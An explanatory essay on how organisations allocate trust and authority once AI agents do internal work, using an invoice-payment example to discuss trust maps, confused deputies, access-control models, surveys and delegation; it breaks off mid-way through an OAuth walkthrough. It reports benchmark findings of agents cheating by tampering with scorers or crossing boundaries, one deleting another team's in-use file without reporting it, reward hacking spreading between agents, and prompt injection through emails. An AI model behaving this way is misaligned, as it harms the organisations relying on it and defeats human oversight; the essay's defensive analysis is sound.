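# Who is trusted inside an organisation once AI agents carry out its internal work

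## How organisations decide whom to trust, and what an AI agent changes

Internal control is the set of rules by which an organisation decides who may ask for something, who may do it, who must agree first and who checks the result. Companies, hospitals and ministries all have some version of it, because mistakes and theft cost money and no manager can watch everything. Accountants, lawyers and, later, computer-security engineers developed these rules for workplaces where people did the work and software stored the results. The rules do not neatly fit an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to choose steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools and data. An organisation can place an agent between its employees to pass on requests, fill in records, and prepare or even give approvals.

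### The payment of an invoice

A company owes a supplier €18,000 for repairs to its offices. A clerk enters the invoice in the accounting system, with the supplier's name and bank account and the order number. A manager compares the invoice with what the department ordered and approves it. A treasurer releases the payment from the company's bank account. Months later, an auditor picks a sample of payments and checks them against the records that the clerk, manager and treasurer left.

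This arrangement depends on five ideas from security and auditing. Authentication is how a system establishes who is making a request. Once the treasurer has entered a password and a code from a phone, the payment system attributes everything done in that session to the treasurer. A principal is anything to which a system can attribute a request or grant a permission, whether a person, a program or an AI agent. Authorisation is the separate decision about what that principal may do. The manager's account might be allowed to approve invoices up to €25,000 and the clerk's account none, so the system would refuse the clerk's approval even after a correct login.

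Under the rule of least privilege, a person or program has only the permissions needed for its current task. A clerk who enters invoices does not need permission to change suppliers' bank details, and an auditor needs to read the records but not edit them. The rule limits the damage if someone steals the clerk's password, or if the clerk makes a mistake or acts dishonestly.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one actor can complete it, or hide an error in it, alone. A clerk who could enter, approve and pay invoices could invent a supplier and send it money. If three people split those steps, the fraud needs an accomplice, and someone other than the clerk can catch a typing error.

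Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. If the repairs never took place, the manager who approved the invoice has to explain why, and may lose a bonus or a job over the answer. Records make accountability possible but do not replace it, because a log can show which account approved a payment even when nobody has to answer for it.

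Now the company adds an AI agent. It reads the invoices that arrive by email, matches them to orders, fills in the accounting record, writes the manager a two-line summary with a recommendation, prepares the approved payments for the treasurer and files a note of its reasons for the auditor. The written procedure stays the same, but the clerk, manager, treasurer and auditor, who used to check one another, now all rely on the same program. The clerk corrects entries instead of making them, the manager reads a summary more often than an invoice, and the auditor's evidence comes partly from the software whose work the auditor is checking.

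### What trust rests on

Even before the agent arrived, the rules did not remove the need for trust. The manager could not inspect the repaired offices before every approval, and at some point had to accept the clerk's entry as correct. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) asked what leads one person in an organisation to trust another in this way. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Here, the manager expects the clerk to do something that matters to the manager, and accepts the risk of loss if the clerk does not, whether or not anyone can monitor the clerk.

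That willingness depends partly on three judgements about the clerk, which Mayer and colleagues call ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a clerk may be excellent with tax codes and useless with foreign currencies. Benevolence is the belief that the clerk wants to do good to the manager. Integrity is the clerk's adherence to principles that the manager finds acceptable. The willingness also depends on the manager, since people differ in how readily they trust anybody before they have evidence.

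Trust in this sense differs from both cooperation and predictability. People cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a control would punish deceit. They can also find someone predictable without trusting them. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Subordinates can predict the reaction, so they keep quiet. An invoice process may therefore run smoothly more because of its controls than because of trust, and a company may not find out which until it removes a control.

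People who do not know each other cannot rely on personal judgements. The treasurer of a large company may never have met the clerk, and the shareholders have met neither. Shapiro (1987) studied trust under these conditions in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, and defined it as a social relationship in which someone invests resources, authority or responsibility in another party, who acts on their behalf for an uncertain future return. The definition does not include the state of mind of the person who invests. The difficulty is that the trustee controls other people's property and supplies information that the recipients lack the expertise or access to verify.

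Societies respond with what Shapiro calls guardians of trust: procedural norms, structural constraints, restrictions on entry to a role, policing, specialists in control, and arrangements that resemble insurance. The invoice process has nearly all of them. The approval limit is a procedural norm, the division between clerk and treasurer is a structural constraint, the accountant's qualification is an entry restriction, and the auditor is a specialist in control. A company can also insure itself against theft by employees. Shapiro worries that the guardians are themselves trustees. Somebody has to trust the auditor, and a company that hires more auditors after a scandal has more people to trust. The protections can even add opportunities for abuse. A company that buys a second AI agent to check its first has the same problem, because it must then trust the second agent.

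### Trusting an agent and relying on one

A company can easily assess an AI agent's ability by counting how often it matches an invoice to the right order, with a separate count for foreign currencies. Integrity applies in part, if it means staying within the limits that the company has set. *Assistant or Actor* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) interprets it this way and points out that the quality of an agent's output and its respect for those limits may diverge. An agent that pays the right supplier the right sum before anyone has approved the payment has shown ability but not integrity. Benevolence is the hardest to apply, because it requires the trustee to want something for the manager's sake, and a long record of helpful output does not settle whether software wants anything.

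Shapiro's guardians also apply unevenly to AI agents. Permission limits, logs and audits can constrain an agent as they constrain a clerk, and tests before deployment can stand in for a professional examination. But an agent has no salary or licence to lose, so any guardian that relies on fear of punishment has to act on a person or company behind the agent.

One could conclude from this that the word "trust" fits only people and institutions. The definition by Mayer and colleagues gives some support to this view, because it covers only trust in an identifiable party whom the trusting person perceives to act with volition. On this view, the manager relies on the agent much as on a calculator, and trusts, if anyone, the colleagues who set it up and the firm that sells the model. This is useful in practice because it keeps attention on those who can answer for a loss. But the definition depends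 on perceived volition, and a manager who exchanges messages with an agent all day may come to see intentions in it. The manager then meets the definition even if the perception is wrong.

Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, take the broader view that a trust relationship arises wherever someone or something relies on an agent's output under uncertainty. The relying party can be an individual developer, an organisation or another AI agent. They build on the computer scientist Ken Thompson's point about compilers, the programs that turn source code into a form a machine can run. Whoever runs a program also relies on the chain of tools that produced it, and cannot inspect that chain directly. The treasurer who releases the €18,000 is in much the same position, looking at an approval that the manager gave after reading the agent's summary.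 An account of trust that covers only pairs of people leaves out the agent. The drawback of the broader view is that "trust" then also covers reliance on a bridge or a thermometer, neither of which can betray anyone. The framework is also conceptual and has yet to be studied empirically.

Each view suits a different purpose. An organisation that wants to know where a bad payment could come from has to check everything the payment relies on, directly or indirectly, including software, but it has to consider only people and institutions when deciding who owes an explanation.

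### What a cheating rate is worth to an employer

An organisation can rely on an agent for good or bad reasons, and some evidence of how agents behave is now public. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models given as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures at the bottom of the ranking, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

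The scenarios belong to 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, Faisal writes, an agent had to free space in a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

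These results make an employer's choice of model a decision about internal control as well as price. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs), so small differences near the top mean little, but they cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The maker's name is a poor guide to a model's conduct, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. A company that moves its invoice agent to a cheaper model may therefore change how the agent behaves without changing its permissions.

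The rate is an average over 25 scenarios, which gives no reason to expect the same percentage of false payments in one accounts department. If it did carry over, a company with 10,000 invoices a year could expect trouble with about 80 of them under GPT-6.2 Astra and 6,280 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that such cheating signals worse trouble where more is at stake, which is a reason for caution but not an estimate of how often that trouble would occur.

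Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that cheating among 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions strictly forbade it, although a prohibition increased cheating in four of the models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026) found that agents which rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. A company that runs a team of agents therefore cannot estimate its risk simply from how often one agent cheats when working alone.

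Tests can also miss some cheating, so AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, which uses an automated monitor to review each agent's reasoning and actions, treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. Cheating is also only one kind of misconduct. When Gray Swan tested resistance to hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest, according to Faisal. For an agent that opens invoices from strangers, that result may matter more than the cheating rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, classes 6.0% as reward hacking, the technical name for gaming a test or target, and 43.4% as overeagerness. The reports are unverified and come from people with a reason to complain, so they can't show how often such incidents happen, but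 they do suggest that an employer should ask about more than cheating.

### Advising, acting after approval and acting alone

The harm any of this conduct can do depends on how far the agent gets before a person steps in. An agent that advises only provides information. It points out to the clerk that the invoice exceeds the order by €600, and people enter the invoice, approve it and pay it. An agent that acts after approval prepares the payment and makes it once the treasurer has given human approval, which is explicit permission for a particular action or plan before it takes effect. An agent that acts alone might pay every invoice under €500 that matches an order, and people learn of the payments afterwards from the records.

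Pranav V and colleagues use a software patch to show why the difference matters. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the patch has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will catch it if it doesn't. If the agent commits the same patch without review, nobody will notice a subtle fault until the software fails in use, so the main concern becomes how severe a failure would be. Consistency also matters more, because the agent will make the next such decision unsupervised. Similarly, with invoice entries, a mediocre agent is tolerable partly because the clerk glances at the screen, and a company that removes that check needs better evidence about the agent.

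The right degree of autonomy for an agent varies from one action to the next. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and rate each on five-point scales. The students gave it wide freedom to find a file or plan a schedule. Their trust dropped most sharply, to 3.10, when it had to email a professor, and this was also where they most wanted it to ask first, at 4.65. Checking coursework before submission carried higher stakes, but students could verify the result, and they did not react the same way. They also disliked the agent acting without showing a preview, even when they rated the output a success. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 20 students and one email task. Still, the proposed explanation, that people are reluctant to delegate actions that are both irreversible and visible to outsiders,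 fits a bank payment well.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a similar design rule in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They would put stricter limits on a financial trade or an external email than on a draft, and would require more trust or more intensive oversight where a task's result is hard to check. For example, it is easier to check whether an invoice matches an order than whether the repairs were worth €18,000.

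All three degrees describe what an agent is permitted to do, which can differ a good deal from what it brings about. An agent that only advises, but writes the summaries a manager uses to approve two hundred invoices a week, may determine the outcome of more payments than an agent that pays small bills on its own. Effective authority is everything a principal can bring about, directly or by steering others, whatever its formal permissions. Working it out requires a map of who can cause what. The main question is who gains or loses effective authority when an organisation introduces an agent. The manager still signs, but may be signing whatever the agent recommended. The clerk may lose the familiarity with suppliers that once made a false invoice look odd. The IT administrator who writes the agent's instructions may now influence every payment the company makes, despite appearing nowhere in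 the payment procedure.

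## Mapping who can cause what through an agent

A company that hands part of its invoice work to an agent can draw a trust map to find out who gained or lost effective authority. The map records who can instruct, give access to, rely on, approve, stop and answer for each person and agent in a workflow. The company can then work out what each of them can cause through the others.

Computer scientists distinguished direct permission from wider influence long before AI agents existed. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) describes two ways users can get information they initially had no direct right to. They can acquire the authority to read it, which is a de jure transfer, or receive the information itself, usually as a copy, which is a de facto transfer. An employee who cannot open the payroll file, but can ask for a summary from an agent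 that can, has de facto access to salaries. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for a related distinction, drawn by the computer scientist Mark Miller, between what a program may do directly and everything it can cause.

### Drawing the map

A map of everything a company does would be unreadable, so it helps to start from one important outcome, such as money leaving the company's bank account. The next step is to list the people, agents, tools and data that can affect it. The list should include outsiders whose messages reach the process, and staff outside the written procedure, such as the IT administrator. It should include data because anyone who can change a supplier's bank details can redirect a payment without touching an invoice.

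Six kinds of link then connect the entries. Each kind needs its own line or colour, because several kinds may connect the same two people.

| Link | Question to ask | Example from the invoice process |
|---|---|---|
| Can instruct | Whose messages or settings can change what this person or agent does? | The administrator writes the agent's instructions |
| Can access | What can this person or agent read, and what can they change? | The clerk can create invoice entries, while the auditor can only read them |
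| Relies on the output of | Whose work does this person or agent use without checking it? | The manager reads the agent's summary and skips the invoice |
| Can approve | Whose agreement does the system require before the next step? | The manager approves invoices up to €25,000 |
| Can stop | Who would find out in time to halt this, and has the means? | The treasurer can hold a payment until the bank sends it |
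| Answers for | Who has to explain the result and bear the consequences? | The manager answers for an approved invoice |

The links should describe how the work actually happens, so the people who do it, and some who live with its results, need to help draw them. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried this with a Dutch city's software for assessing welfare claims. In workshops, municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups mapped the system around the software. Their maps were control structures, a related kind of diagram that accident investigators use. The participants helped reveal hazards that the software's entry in the city's public register of algorithms did not, including claimants' inability to contest a wrongful decision. There were only eight participants, so the study is better evidence that such workshops can find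 hidden hazards than of how often they do.

Once the links are in place, anyone can work out a principal's effective authority in four steps:

1. Write down every step of the process that the principal can carry out directly.
2. Add every person or agent that the principal can instruct, and everyone who relies on the principal's output without checking it.
3. Add whatever those people and agents can do.
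4. Repeat the second and third steps for each new name until the list stops growing.

The principal can cause the outcome alone if the final list contains every step the outcome requires, including approvals. A chain breaks where someone checks the request against evidence that the principal cannot alter. For example, a manager breaks it by reading the original order, not just a summary. Someone with the power to stop a payment breaks the chain only if they hear of the payment in time.

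Repeating the mapping matters because, as Pranav V and colleagues argue, reliance passes along a chain. The mapping is also worth doing for pairs of agents. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) lists as a threat two agents that together perform actions neither could perform alone.

The "answers for" link adds nothing to anyone's effective authority. The company uses it at the end, comparing it with the other links to look for people who can cause a payment without having to explain it, or who must explain payments they had no chance to stop.

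### The invoice process with and without the agent

Before the agent arrives, the clerk enters each invoice, the manager approves it and the treasurer releases the payment. The clerk can cause only the entry, because the manager compares each invoice with the order. The manager can approve only invoices the clerk has entered, and the treasurer can release only payments the manager has approved. So none of them can complete a payment alone. The clerk and the manager could complete one together if the treasurer releases anything that carries an approval, and the company may decide to accept that risk.

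Now suppose the company gives the agent the permissions of all three roles and lets 40 employees message it, including the clerk, manager and treasurer. The agent can enter, approve and release, so its list is complete at the first step. If nothing checks who is asking, each of the 40 can have the agent do anything on that list. The number of employees who can cause a payment alone rises from zero to 40, and the receptionist can now do so just as the treasurer can. The administrator who writes the agent's instructions can also cause one, which makes 41. No employee's own permissions have changed, and the accounting system would still refuse the receptionist who tried to approve an invoice directly.

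The agent might refuse a strange request from the receptionist, but that depends on the model's judgement, and models differ widely in how well they keep to limits, as the cheating tests described earlier showed. It is therefore safer to include the link in the map.

Suppliers may also have some influence, because the agent reads their emails. A dashed line represents this, since they have no recognised right to instruct the agent and it may ignore anything in an email that resembles an order. If the invoice address is public, anyone who can send an email also has a dashed line to the agent.

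| Arrangement | Who can cause a payment alone |
|---|---|
| People carry out all three steps | Nobody |
| The agent has all three roles' permissions and takes requests from 40 employees | Each of the 40, the administrator and the agent itself; possibly anyone who can email it |
| The agent only prepares entries and summaries; the manager and treasurer check them against the invoice and order | Nobody |
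| The agent only prepares entries and summaries; the manager and treasurer decide from the summaries | Nobody according to the permissions; in practice anyone who can steer the agent, unless the manager or treasurer looks further |

The last two arrangements give the agent identical permissions but differ in their "relies on" links, which a company can discover only by watching people work. The simplest fix for the second arrangement is to make the system check who is asking, for instance by limiting the agent to the permissions of the employee it is working for.

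### The confused deputy

In the second arrangement, the agent has legitimate authority to pay and uses it for someone who has none. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers wanted a compiler to save statistics about its own use, so they gave it permission to write to files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

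Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the permission on its home directory, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the permission. Blocking the name of the billing file would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some of its applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which a user without access to that file would not have had.

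The invoice agent also combines the company's permission to pay with a request from whoever sent the message. Like the compiler's code, a shared mailbox can be harmless for years, then become a route to the bank account when the agent that reads it receives payment permissions. A company should therefore redraw the map whenever an agent gains a permission, even if its instructions stay the same.

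An agent is harder to repair than Hardy's compiler, because the text it reads can act as an instruction. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. A programmer can write a database query so that the database never treats a customer's name as a command. But a language model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text together and predicts the next piece of text, or token. Nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from information. Developers can reduce the risk by labelling outside text or training a model to prioritise their instructions, but David C doubts that such measures will ever remove it, and calls these models "inherently confusable".

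On the map, every document an agent reads therefore creates a possible "can instruct" link from anyone who can write in it. These documents include the supplier's email and the comment field in the order database, which half the company can edit. David C advises designers to judge the possible harm as if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. The post also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a supplier's email could then do only what the supplier could do, which does not include paying invoices. The rule would remove the dashed line completely, but the company would have to separate the agent that reads emails from whatever makes payments, and be careful about what passes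 between them.

### Organisation charts, permission lists and NGAC

An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, and often who answers for a department, but not who can cause what through an agent. It has no obvious place for an agent that works for five departments, and it would not show that the receptionist can now reach the bank account through an agent. The IT administrator may be three levels below the treasurer and still influence more payments.

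A permission list records what each account can do directly. In the example, the agent's row would be alarming and the other 40 would be unchanged. The list leaves out messages, reliance and accountability. Even the agent's row may be too coarse, because permission to send email does not specify which emails it may send, as Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI*.

Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard that researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped to develop, is much closer to a trust map because it stores permissions as a graph. *A Comparison of Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Standards* (Ferraiolo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2016) describes its four kinds of relation. Assignments put users into groups and files into collections. Associations give a group certain rights over a collection. Prohibitions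 are exceptions that override those rights. Obligations change the graph when specified events occur. A clerk can read an invoice if the clerk belongs to a group, the invoice belongs to a collection, and an association gives that group the right to read that collection. If the invoice falls under several policies, each must supply such an association.

Unlike a list, NGAC lets an administrator efficiently look up both what one user can reach and who can reach one file. It can also use an obligation to bar a user from releasing an invoice once that user has approved it. But building the graph by hand from written policies is slow expert work, and a single error can give unintended access, as *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) notes.

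Whether NGAC would catch the 40 employees depends on how the company registers the agent. In NGAC, a running program takes on the attributes of the user who started it. If each employee starts the agent as their own program, the receptionist's request fails because the receptionist has no right to pay. If the company registers the agent as a user with all three roles, the request succeeds, but the graph still contains no right to pay for any of the other employees, even though they can cause payments through the agent. An administrator could add the agent's inbox as a file to which 40 people can write, but under NGAC's rule for deriving rights, that access implies nothing about payments. NGAC also has no relation for "relies on" or "answers for".

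The trust map and NGAC can work together. Ferraiolo and colleagues describe obligations that change a program's permissions based on what it has read, so that a program that opens top-secret data can no longer write anywhere less secret. A company that finds the suppliers' dashed line on its trust map could use the same mechanism to stop the agent's program from releasing money after it opens an outside email.

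Permissions also change, so a graph that is safe today may become unsafe after a few changes. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether any sequence of permitted changes could give someone access they lack now. They proved that this question is coNP-complete, even when each change is a single operation and the possible users and files are finite, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. Their algorithm examines at most about 1.45ⁿ combinations, where *n* is the number of possible links that may conflict with one another, while a naive search needs at least about 2ⁿ. For 60 such links, that is about 5 billion combinations instead of a billion billion. Roles that one person may not hold together, such as preparing and authorising pay cheques, push the algorithm close to its worst case. For an older and more flexible model of permissions,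 some versions of the question are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

### Bounding effects when nobody can list the paths

The future of a permission graph is already hard to foresee, and agents seem to make the task hopeless. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. The agent may discover a file or choose another tool only after seeing intermediate results. Two plans for the same task can also have different effects. For example, an agent can draft a report on the company's own computers, or it can send the same records to an outside service that drafts it, which discloses them to another firm. Nobody could finish mapping every path the agent might take, and the map would be wrong by the next task.

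The objection rules out any map that lists plans, but the four-step procedure instead assumes that the agent may use any of its permissions, in any order, at the request of anyone who can reach it. This overstates what will happen on a normal day, but it gives a limit that holds even for plans nobody has thought of. If the bank accepts payment orders only from the treasurer's account, and the agent can neither use that account nor influence the treasurer, no plan the agent follows can result in a payment.

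Wei and Xiong formalise this reasoning. They define an effect as a consequence such as disclosing a file to a certain person or spending a certain sum. Let *C* be the set of effects that the company has granted for a task. For each tool call *c* that the agent makes, let *κ(c)* be a certified list of everything the call could cause. The system allows the call only if *κ(c)* ⊆ *C*, meaning that every effect on the list has been granted. If the list is complete and no effect can bypass the check, then every effect that occurs belongs to *C*, whatever the agent planned or read.

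Suppose the company grants the agent one effect, a payment of €18,000 to the repair firm's account on file. If an email leads the agent to try another account, the system refuses the call because it is outside the grant. If the grant covers payments to any registered supplier, the email could still influence which supplier gets the money. Wei and Xiong accept this. They prove that outside text cannot widen the set of permitted effects, but not that it cannot influence which of those effects the agent brings about.

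The result depends heavily on the lists being complete. For an outside service whose workings are hidden, someone has to compile the list from documentation, tests and observed behaviour, and an omission breaks the guarantee without warning. If a list is too broad, the system refuses harmless calls. Limiting each agent also does not limit the task as a whole, since two agents allowed one purchase each can make two. Wei and Xiong specify the model but have not measured it in use, so how often it would stall real work is unknown.

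Such a bound also does not cover effects that pass through people. The certified list for "write a summary for the manager" can include the summary and its reader, but not the approvals the manager will later base on that summary. A company that checks every call therefore still needs the "relies on" links.

Wei and Xiong also propose an over-grant index, which a company could apply to its own map. When the grant covers everything the task needs, the index is the share of granted effects that the task doesn't need. An agent that is granted ten effects and needs four of them scores 0.6. Zhou and Zhang similarly argue that evaluators should look at which unauthorised effects remain possible as well as what the agent did, because a well-behaved agent with the whole company's permissions would pass a test of behaviour alone.

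### How complete real inventories are

A company can only make this map if it knows which agents it has. In a 2026 survey by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. It did the research for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from worrying results.

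The figure in Mascellino's title includes near misses. According to TechInformed, 65% of respondents reported that an agent had acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access". That total combines the 29% who reported a measurable impact with the 36% who caught a near miss before any material harm, so fewer than half of the organisations it counts had suffered an impact they could measure. Just over a third of respondents knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure. A company without a reliable inventory may also have missed some incidents. Even if the 202 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 65% would be about seven points either way.

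The answers about permissions are more useful for judging how accurate a company's own map would be. Although 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had only the access they needed, just 32.7% gave agents least privilege. Just over 46% could not easily produce a full audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. About 30% of pilot projects had ended or stopped indefinitely, and many left behind credentials and access to live systems. A company could easily leave these abandoned agents off its map because nobody uses them any more.

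A larger survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, had similar results. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, a Help Net Security article, that 70% now allow AI decisions and actions that "would have required human approval a year ago". That wording is broad enough to include a company that stopped reviewing one kind of routine email, so the figure does not mean that 70% let agents move money unsupervised. The commentary in the article comes from a vice-president of Illumio, a security vendor.

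In the same survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Zorz also reports that only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. The Illumio vice-president says this is because such definitions are hard to write for a new agent, so companies postpone them until they understand it better, and "that day rarely comes".

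Other surveys suggest the same, though vendors are behind some of them too. In *Global CISO Insights 2026*, from the identity software vendor Okta, fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently tell where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises. Only 8% of respondents in its research said that their agents never exceed their intended permissions, compared with about a third in EMA's survey who knew of no such case. Part of that gap may arise because respondents can know of no case without being sure that it never happens. No single rate from these surveys deserves much weight.

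CoSAI recommends that companies first find and register every agent and get rid of shared accounts. A company that cannot yet do this for all its agents can still map its most sensitive processes by working backwards. For payments, the bank and the accounting system have records of every account that can release one. The company can ask which person or program uses each account, who can instruct that user and whose output the user relies on. This search will find an unregistered agent that can release payments if the agent has its own account, but if it uses the treasurer's login, the records will show only the treasurer.

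## Whose authority an agent uses

Whether an investigator can later tell an agent's payment from a person's depends on how the company connected the agent to its systems. The table shows how each of the four common arrangements works when the invoice agent creates an entry that the clerk asked for.

| Arrangement | What reaches the accounting system | What an investigator can learn later |
|---|---|---|
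| The agent borrows the clerk's login | A request from the clerk | The clerk's account made the entry, but either the clerk or the agent could have been using it |
| The agent uses a shared service account, which belongs to software and not to a person | A request from the service account | Some program with the account's key made the entry, for an unknown person |
| The agent has its own identity and permissions | A request from the invoice agent | The invoice agent made the entry, but only the agent's own records can show who asked |
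| The agent has its own identity and acts for a named person | A request from the invoice agent on behalf of the clerk | The agent made the entry with the clerk's authority, though the clerk may not have wanted this particular entry |

An agent that logs in with a person's credentials is impersonating that person, and systems cannot tell the two apart. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, points out that an organisation can limit impersonation to certain rights, a short period or a single use. A shared password has none of these limits. An agent that logs in as a clerk can also read the clerk's payslips and request the clerk's holidays, and the clerk may have to answer for an entry that the agent made at night.

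A shared service account keeps the agent out of the clerk's payslips but makes its actions hard to tell apart from those of other programs. If five programs use the same key, the company can't cut off one of them without changing the key for all five. The account also tends to collect every permission that any of the five needs, which violates the principle of least privilege.

An agent with its own identity avoids both problems, and this works well for tasks that nobody in particular requests, such as a nightly search for duplicate invoices. But when 40 employees can message the agent, its requests to the accounting system look the same whether the treasurer or the receptionist asked. The company then needs delegation, which gives the agent part of a person's authority while still identifying it as a separate actor.

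### BNY's digital employees

The American bank BNY gives AI agents their own identities. In July 2025 it had dozens of "digital employees" with system logins and human line managers, according to HR Grapevine's *BNY Mellon gives agentic AI 'staff' logins & human managers* (2025). By February 2026 it had 134, according to Picker and Shah's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (CNBC, 2026). Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm* later put the number at nearly 140. Each digital employee has its own number in the staff directory and a supervisor who gives it work and checks the results. Microsoft supplies BNY with software and cloud services, so its account is partly an advertisement.

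Microsoft describes a digital employee at BNY that repairs cross-border payments. It reads the address on a payment, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. BNY kept the task this narrow so that it could trust and audit the result. A login for such a task needs few permissions, and any other use of it would stand out in the records.

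The login may still cover more than one agent. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) explains that a digital employee can be a bundle of agents. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, said that the bank gives the bundle a login and an email address so that it can "operate as a human would inside the environment". An investigator can therefore trace a mistake from the login to the bundle, but needs further records to find which agent made it and which request started the work.

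A named manager gives people someone to ask about a digital employee, but does not guarantee close supervision. Picker and Shah report that Rachel Lewis, then BNY's head of payment operations, oversaw nine digital employees along with thousands of people. No one managing that many can personally follow each payment, so supervision depends largely on the staff who review the corrections.

### The "speaks for" relation

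Computer scientists could describe borrowed and delegated authority precisely long before companies used AI agents. In the early 1990s, a request to open a file might pass from a user through a workstation, an operating system and a program on another machine. The machine that stored the file had to decide whose request it was. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) addressed this problem using a relation between principals called "speaks for".

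Principal A speaks for principal B if, whenever A says something, we can treat B as having said it too. "Says" is a technical term here that covers any request or assertion, including one that arrives from a program or over a network connection. In symbols, with *s* for a statement:

If A ⇒ B and A says *s*, then B says *s*.

The clerk's login session speaks for the clerk, so the accounting system treats a request from the session as the clerk's. The relation also passes along a chain, so if the clerk speaks for the group of invoice staff, the session does too, and the system can give it access to anything open to that group.

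A principal can let another speak for it by saying so, which Lampson and colleagues call a handoff. They justify the rule by noting that the second principal could have asked the first to make the statement anyway. But a clerk who hands authority to an AI agent loses the chance to refuse a foolish request, because the agent can then make it without asking.

A full handoff gives the agent all of the clerk's authority, so it works much like a borrowed login. Lampson and colleagues offer two ways to hand over less. The clerk can adopt a role, written "clerk as invoice entry", which has less authority than the clerk. The clerk can also delegate to the agent, which creates a new principal, "agent for clerk". An administrator can then give that principal its own permissions.

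To delegate, the clerk first states that the agent may act on the clerk's behalf, and the agent then accepts. Both have to consent because a request from "agent for clerk" is supposed to come from both. Without the clerk's statement, an agent that says "the clerk wants this" is only quoting the clerk, and Lampson and colleagues warn that whoever quotes may be mistaken or lying. An invoice agent that writes "approved by the manager" in a payment record is also only quoting, so the treasurer needs evidence from the manager, such as an approval from the manager's own session.

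### A token exchange, step by step

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access, puts delegation into practice with tokens. A token is a small data file, usually signed, that a program presents with its requests. An authorisation server issues tokens, and the systems that receive them check them. The clerk's agent could obtain a token that names both the clerk and itself as follows:

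1. The clerk logs in and receives a token that identifies the clerk. It can include a field called `may_act`, which names the invoice agent as a permitted representative.
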